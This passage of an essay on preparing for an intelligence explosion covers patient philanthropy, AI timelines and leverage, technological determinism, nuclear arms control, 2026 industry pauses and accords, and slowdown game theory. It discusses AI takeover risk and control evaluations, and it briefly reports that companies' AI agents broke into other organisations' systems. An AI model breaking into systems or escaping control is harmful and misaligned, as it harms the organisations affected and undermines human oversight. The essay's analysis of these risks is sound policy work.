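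They think a donor who invests with AI in mind could plausibly see returns of 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to expect what is coming. They also think the money would then be easier to use. A charity that wants a thousand more researchers today has to find, hire and train them, which takes years. Once AI can replace human labour, the charity could assign as many AI researchers as it could afford to neglected subjects such as defence against biological weapons or population ethics. Donors who adapted faster might also find bargains that slow-moving institutions had missed. This is in effect the inductive argument, with decades of learning happening in a few years.

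In a draft of this argument, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the charitable funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. Her first reason is that many other future donors already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the money going to a cause. If she waits until her investments have grown tenfold, she will have $10 billion, but other donors may by then be giving $1 trillion a year, so her share would be about 1%.

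The example uses invented sums, but it reverses Trammell's usual advice. His patient donor waits because others spend early. If the others can't sell their stock yet, money is scarcer now than it will be later. How much this matters depends, as before, on whether a donor's impact comes from the amount they give or their share of the total. In the example, waiting turns $1 billion into $10 billion, with a 50% chance of being able to use it in time. If ten times the money buys ten times as much useful research, waiting does five times as much good on average. If only the share matters and everyone else's wealth also grows tenfold, waiting does half as much.

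Carol N also fears that people will have lost much of their influence by the time MacAskill wants to spend the money. Giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds to her like letting AI take over. She would rather spend while people still hold power, for example on getting wise leaders elected before an explosion begins. Her objection is strong if the explosion leads quickly to a lock-in or an AI takeover, since donors' property rights may then no longer be honoured. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* also raises the possibility that future people will be so rich that philanthropy can do little for them. In either case, the savings might be especially useful for only a few months or years, and a donor who misjudged the timing could miss that period altogether.

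The two sides agree on more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill says that the best grants today may be those that help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that ordinary grants do much the same, because new organisations need years to work out what they are doing and earn people's trust. A grant to a young safety institute could therefore count as either spending or investment, which is the ambiguity Mogensen complained of. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from a series of real projects, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. If so, donors who save nearly everything until the explosion will have had very little practice when they give away enormous sums.

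The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, according to the Forethought episode's notes. Someone with $5,000 can usually find a good use for all of it now, whereas someone with $5 billion may not be able to.

### If AI comes sooner or later

Donors and researchers also have to decide which future to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good someone can expect to do if a given timeline turns out to be correct, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

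People often assume that the shortest timeline offers the most leverage, because the danger of AI takeover is greater and fewer people are working on it. Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows. They therefore multiply two quantities:

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × expected value of the future without a takeover

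To estimate the second quantity, they each guessed four probabilities: that humanity would avoid extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes, give power to people with good enough values, and work out and combine those values correctly. MacAskill's guesses for 2027 were 80.1%, 98.5%, 16.0% and 34.5%, which multiply to about 0.044, where 1 would mean certain success.

| AI research automated by | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
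|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

They both rate 2035 highest. If AI comes sooner, a sudden intelligence explosion makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If it comes later, China is more likely to lead, which they expect would give authoritarian governments more control over the future. By their figures, someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by roughly 30% to 50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one.

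They think experienced researchers and policy specialists may well meet this condition, since they can start today and there is little time to train anyone else. Donors probably don't, because a new field can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. The note puts past growth in the effective altruism community's resources at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, the resources would grow about two- to sixfold in eight more years. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should perhaps prepare for 2045, because takeover is less likely on that timeline, so their work is less likely to be wasted.

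*Timelines to what?* assigns three times as much leverage to worlds where AI arrives before 2029 as to worlds where it arrives between 2029 and 2036. The multiplier comes from a survey on a slightly different question and, according to the post, may be quite wrong. If Forethought's estimates of the future's value are right, people would have to reduce takeover risk about four times as much on the short timeline as on the medium one to have that much more leverage. That seems possible for a researcher inside a leading AI company but unlikely for a foundation that has not yet hired staff.

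Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their own estimates. They first expected the future to be worth more if AI came later, but changed their minds while making them. They say they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

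## Can anyone steer the transition, and would they know which way?

Taylor and MacAskill assume in their estimates that somebody can reduce the risk of an AI takeover. People can do this only if they have a real choice about how AI develops and can tell which options would help.

### Does competition leave a choice?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version based on competition, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. A country may refuse a technology because of religion, habit or fear. But if the technology makes its rivals richer or better armed, the country will eventually have to copy them or risk defeat. So the technologies that spread are the ones that help their users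 compete, whatever people would have preferred.

The spread of farming fits this account, and so does the history of guns in Japan. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking, and for two hundred years no enemy was close or strong enough to make them regret it. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about fifty years Japan had industrialised and defeated the Russian navy.

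Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale they study. Someone who follows one laboratory for five years will see people arguing and changing their minds, while someone who compares all countries over five centuries will mostly see the results of selection through competition. This matters for a hinge of history because selection takes time. If AI made some arrangement permanent within a few years, competition might never correct it, and a choice made in one laboratory could last.

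Some writers claim much more than Dafoe does. Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be surer of the singularity than of the process that would produce it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, accepts that each technology eventually stops improving, but he thinks the next one always improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. Fisher and Severini call this position strong transformationalism. In the weaker form, which they attribute to Bostrom, radical change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible.

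Fisher and Severini suspect that confidence in the weaker form comes from the stronger one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected arguments from exponential curves and relied on surveys of experts instead. But only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and people who expect AGI were probably more likely to respond. Sceptics have also made bad forecasts from curves. In 2005 Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at about 72%, but American internet use has since passed 90%.

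Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think someone is bound to build it have a strong reason to build it first. If Fisher and Severini are right, persuading people that AGI isn't inevitable would slow the race. It would help much less on Dafoe's account, because even doubters have to respond once a rival starts to profit. Belief probably better explains why companies began to spend so heavily on AGI than why they would find it hard to stop.

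### Atomic energy in 1946

Nuclear weapons are a good test because some of the people who built them recognised early what they might lead to. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to reach an understanding with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, under James Franck, also predicted one.

In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, with Robert Oppenheimer as their leading scientist, proposed a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. They didn't think inspectors could reliably stop a country that ran its own nuclear plants from making bombs. They therefore recommended that an international authority control the uranium mines and operate the dangerous plants itself, so that everyone would have clear warning if a government seized one.

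Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them, and said the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the bombs and then work out supervision. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

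Either proposal would have left one side exposed while the other kept an advantage. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945, and his scientists exploded their first bomb in 1949. Perhaps no wording would have persuaded him to stop, so competition prevented an agreement even though people understood the danger.

Later efforts to control nuclear weapons went better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground, and in 1968 they opened a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature. Only nine countries have them today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But governments have abandoned some agreements,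 such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and none of the major powers has disarmed.

Verification made a large difference to arms control. Satellites can count missile silos, but the countries that banned biological weapons in 1972 set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme for years afterwards. AI falls between these cases, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but a better training method may fit in a short file. Nuclear diplomats also had 17 years to try again between the failure of 1946 and the test ban, while people trying to control an intelligence explosion might not get a second attempt.

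### What companies and governments did in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Clark, comparing his position to driving a car, complained, "I don't have a brake pedal" (Quartz, 2026). The same month Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. According to The Decoder, Amodei wanted independent experts to test every advanced model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, and automate AI research. A government agency would be able to block models that failed, as aviation authorities can ground aircraft. Neither Anthropic's call nor Amodei's proposals were binding.

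On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called Pacing the Frontier, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter does not bind the signatories or the companies.

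The government had already shown that it could restrict access to AI models. By the time of the letter, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But these restrictions limited who could use finished models, and an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company even while its models were withheld from customers.

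Companies also stopped some work themselves after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models in late September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Each company could end its pause whenever it chose.

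These pauses count against the idea that nobody in a race can ever stop. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory, because a leading company can lose two weeks without losing its position. Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. As Dafoe's theory would predict, it weakened that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer have to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

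In a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the signatories urged AI companies to negotiate a common pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to move faster than governments. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI reported that Altman promised to match the commitment and that Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. Critics can now hold Anthropic and OpenAI to their public promises about evaluators, but neither company has promised to slow down.

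On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue whose next exchange is due by November, according to Axios. The channel and dialogue may help prevent misunderstandings, but they don't oblige either country to limit what it builds.

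### Why a joint slowdown is difficult

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying after the break-ins, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Suppose two developers each gain 3 a year if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In any single year each has a reason to race, so both gain 1 instead of 3.

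Rival countries have more reason to cooperate if they face the same choice every year, because each can punish the other the next year for cheating. MacAskill relies on this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would prefer a slower intelligence explosion, since they might lose power if the economy doubled every six months, and he expects spies to discover cheating quickly.

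Whether this works depends on how much a cheat could gain before anyone responded. Suppose each developer values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Cheating brings 5 in the first year and 1 a year after that, which is worth 14 in total. But if the head start proves decisive, the cheat gets 5 every year, worth 50. With q as the chance of a decisive head start, cheating is worth:

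14(1 − q) + 50q = 14 + 36q

This exceeds 30 if q is above about 44%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a faster explosion would make an agreement both more valuable and harder to keep.

MacAskill adds that superintelligence could create so much wealth that the leader could afford to share it. He would rather have 80% of that wealth for certain than an 80% chance of all of it. That makes sense for someone who wants to be rich, because the last fifth adds little to an enormous fortune. But this reasoning may not persuade a leader who wants control, because a rival with 20% of the world's power could still be a threat.

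### Buying time

Forethought's essay lists several ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Governments could require safety tests for AI systems that do AI research, or agree on how many chips and power stations to build each year. Limits on physical construction would be easier to check than limits on software. A country with a secure lead could keep people involved in important decisions. It could also choose not to pool its companies' chips, since pooling would give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power. MacAskill warns that a single project with a long lead could become powerful enough to rule everyone else, so he prefers a lead that several companies or democratic countries share.

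He also wants to delay large claims on space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured even a small part of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Countries could agree to limits that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. A clause in an otherwise ordinary treaty could require international consent before anyone claimed resources beyond the solar system. Few governments would object today, because they don't expect the clause to matter, but for the same reason they might abandon it as soon as it did.

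MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, an international project to build communications satellites, began with interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them nine years later. The promise of renegotiation helped bring other countries in. If AI greatly sped up events, 20 years might be far too long, so MacAskill also suggests setting the limit by how much computation AI systems have done.

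The most detailed of these plans is *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which MacAskill published on 26 January 2026 alongside several papers on an international AGI project, according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*. Under his plan, a panel of experts, guided by technical tests and economic data, would decide when an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would commit in advance to pausing its most advanced AI development for one month at that point and holding a convention. Any country that verifiably paused too could send delegates, who would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once governments no longer needed human soldiers.

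A fixed threshold would give politicians a definite event to prepare for within a gradual process. Delegates would know more than people do now, and AI could help them deliberate. A country with a lead of more than a month could also pause for a month and still be ahead. OpenAI's two-week pause makes such a pause look more realistic than it did in January, although it is much easier for one company to stop some of its own training than for several countries to stop at once.

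MacAskill concedes that the plan would be too slow if AI took off within days or weeks, and unnecessary if the takeoff lasted many years. The United States would probably still make the main decisions, and might soon be strong enough to ignore the treaties. A commenter worried that people would wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers building up gradually. The panel would depend heavily on AI companies for its evidence, since they know most about how far AI has automated their research. MacAskill says he doesn't currently plan to develop the idea further.

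### Cluelessness

Even people with the power to change the outcome may not know what to change. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem. She calls the first simple cluelessness and doesn't think it should worry anyone much. For example, helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the timing of their day, which may affect which children people conceive and who is alive in 300 years. This could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but walking past could just as easily do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

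She is more troubled by complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no obvious way to weigh them. Saving children's lives in a poor country, for example, may change the size of its population for generations. There are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad, and they don't cancel out merely because they conflict.

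AI safety has had this problem from the beginning. Some of OpenAI's founders feared what others might do with AGI and wanted a more responsible organisation to build it. Their success encouraged others to compete with them. Researchers who hoped to make AI follow people's wishes helped develop a way to train it on human judgements of its answers, which also made chatbots good enough to sell. Someone who supported either effort in 2017 could reasonably have expected it to reduce the danger, but it is still hard to say whether it did.

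Greaves suggests that a person in this position may have no single probability to work with. In the earlier worked example, someone with a chance p of pushing in the right direction has an expected gain of 0.8(2p − 1). If every value of p from 45% to 65% seems reasonable to them, the expected gain could be anything from −0.08 to 0.24, and picking the middle of the range would be arbitrary. They could still gather evidence, but it would have to rule out every value of p below 50% before they could be confident that acting was better than doing nothing.

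People who succeed in giving AI the values they think are good could make their moral mistakes permanent. If a conscientious European of 1600 had trained a powerful AI and made its values permanent, it might still be persecuting people for witchcraft. People today are presumably making moral mistakes they haven't noticed, too. MacAskill thinks nobody yet knows what rights AI systems should have. Conscious systems could suffer in enormous numbers if they have no rights, but if every system that can copy itself gets a vote, people could lose control of their governments within days.

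### Is it safe to keep options open?

One reply is that people don't need to know what the best future looks like. They can prevent extinction, avoid irreversible decisions, and leave the choice of future to successors who know more. Liberals, socialists and religious believers could all support this if each group expected to win people over in time.

Suppose people must choose between two plans for the future, one worth 100 and the other worth 0, and they have no idea which is which. If they choose now, the expected value is 50. If they wait until they have an 80% chance of choosing correctly, it is 80. Now let d be the chance that a catastrophe destroys everything while they wait, and k the chance that whatever is holding the decision open becomes permanent and leaves a mediocre future worth 30. Waiting is then worth:

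80(1 − d − k) + 30k = 80 − 80d − 50k

If both risks are 10%, waiting is worth 67 and is clearly better than choosing at random. If both are 25%, waiting is worth 47.5 and is slightly worse. Waiting is also pointless if the later decision-makers have learned nothing, or if they know which plan is better but prefer the other because it suits them.

The risk of catastrophe during a delay looks fairly small on Ord's figures. The risks other than AI total about 3.5% over a century, or 0.035% a year. Even if aligned AI would end those risks, a one-year delay would lower the total risk if it cut the AI risk from 10% to 9.96%. But a delay could raise the AI risk, for example if careful developers stopped and careless ones caught up.

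Delay also means more deaths among people alive today, since about 60 million people die each year and AI might soon be able to save many of them. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for someone who counts all future lives equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone dying of cancer has no reason to accept that trade-off, and governments answer mostly to people now alive, so even a delay that longtermists consider minor may be hard to defend to voters.

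Preventing extinction is good on most moral views, but not all. People who care mainly about avoiding suffering may think a long future would contain so much of it that survival would be a loss. A common answer is that survivors can still change course if they come to agree, whereas extinction is irreversible. That is a good answer if power remains widely shared, but in a permanent dictatorship, the people who understood the mistake couldn't correct it.

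The institutions that keep options open could themselves cause that kind of lock-in, as Hanson warned about MacAskill's long period of reflection. An authority able to close any dangerous data centre would have a plausible reason to resist abolition, since the danger might return. Baruch's plan had a milder version of the same problem, because its protection depended on denying governments a veto over punishments.

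Expiry and review dates help only if people are willing to act on them. Robert Peel reintroduced the British income tax in 1842 for three years. It still expires every year, and Parliament always renews it. The United Nations Charter provided for members to consider, after ten years, holding a general conference to review it. They have never held one, and the five countries that won a permanent veto in 1945 still have it.
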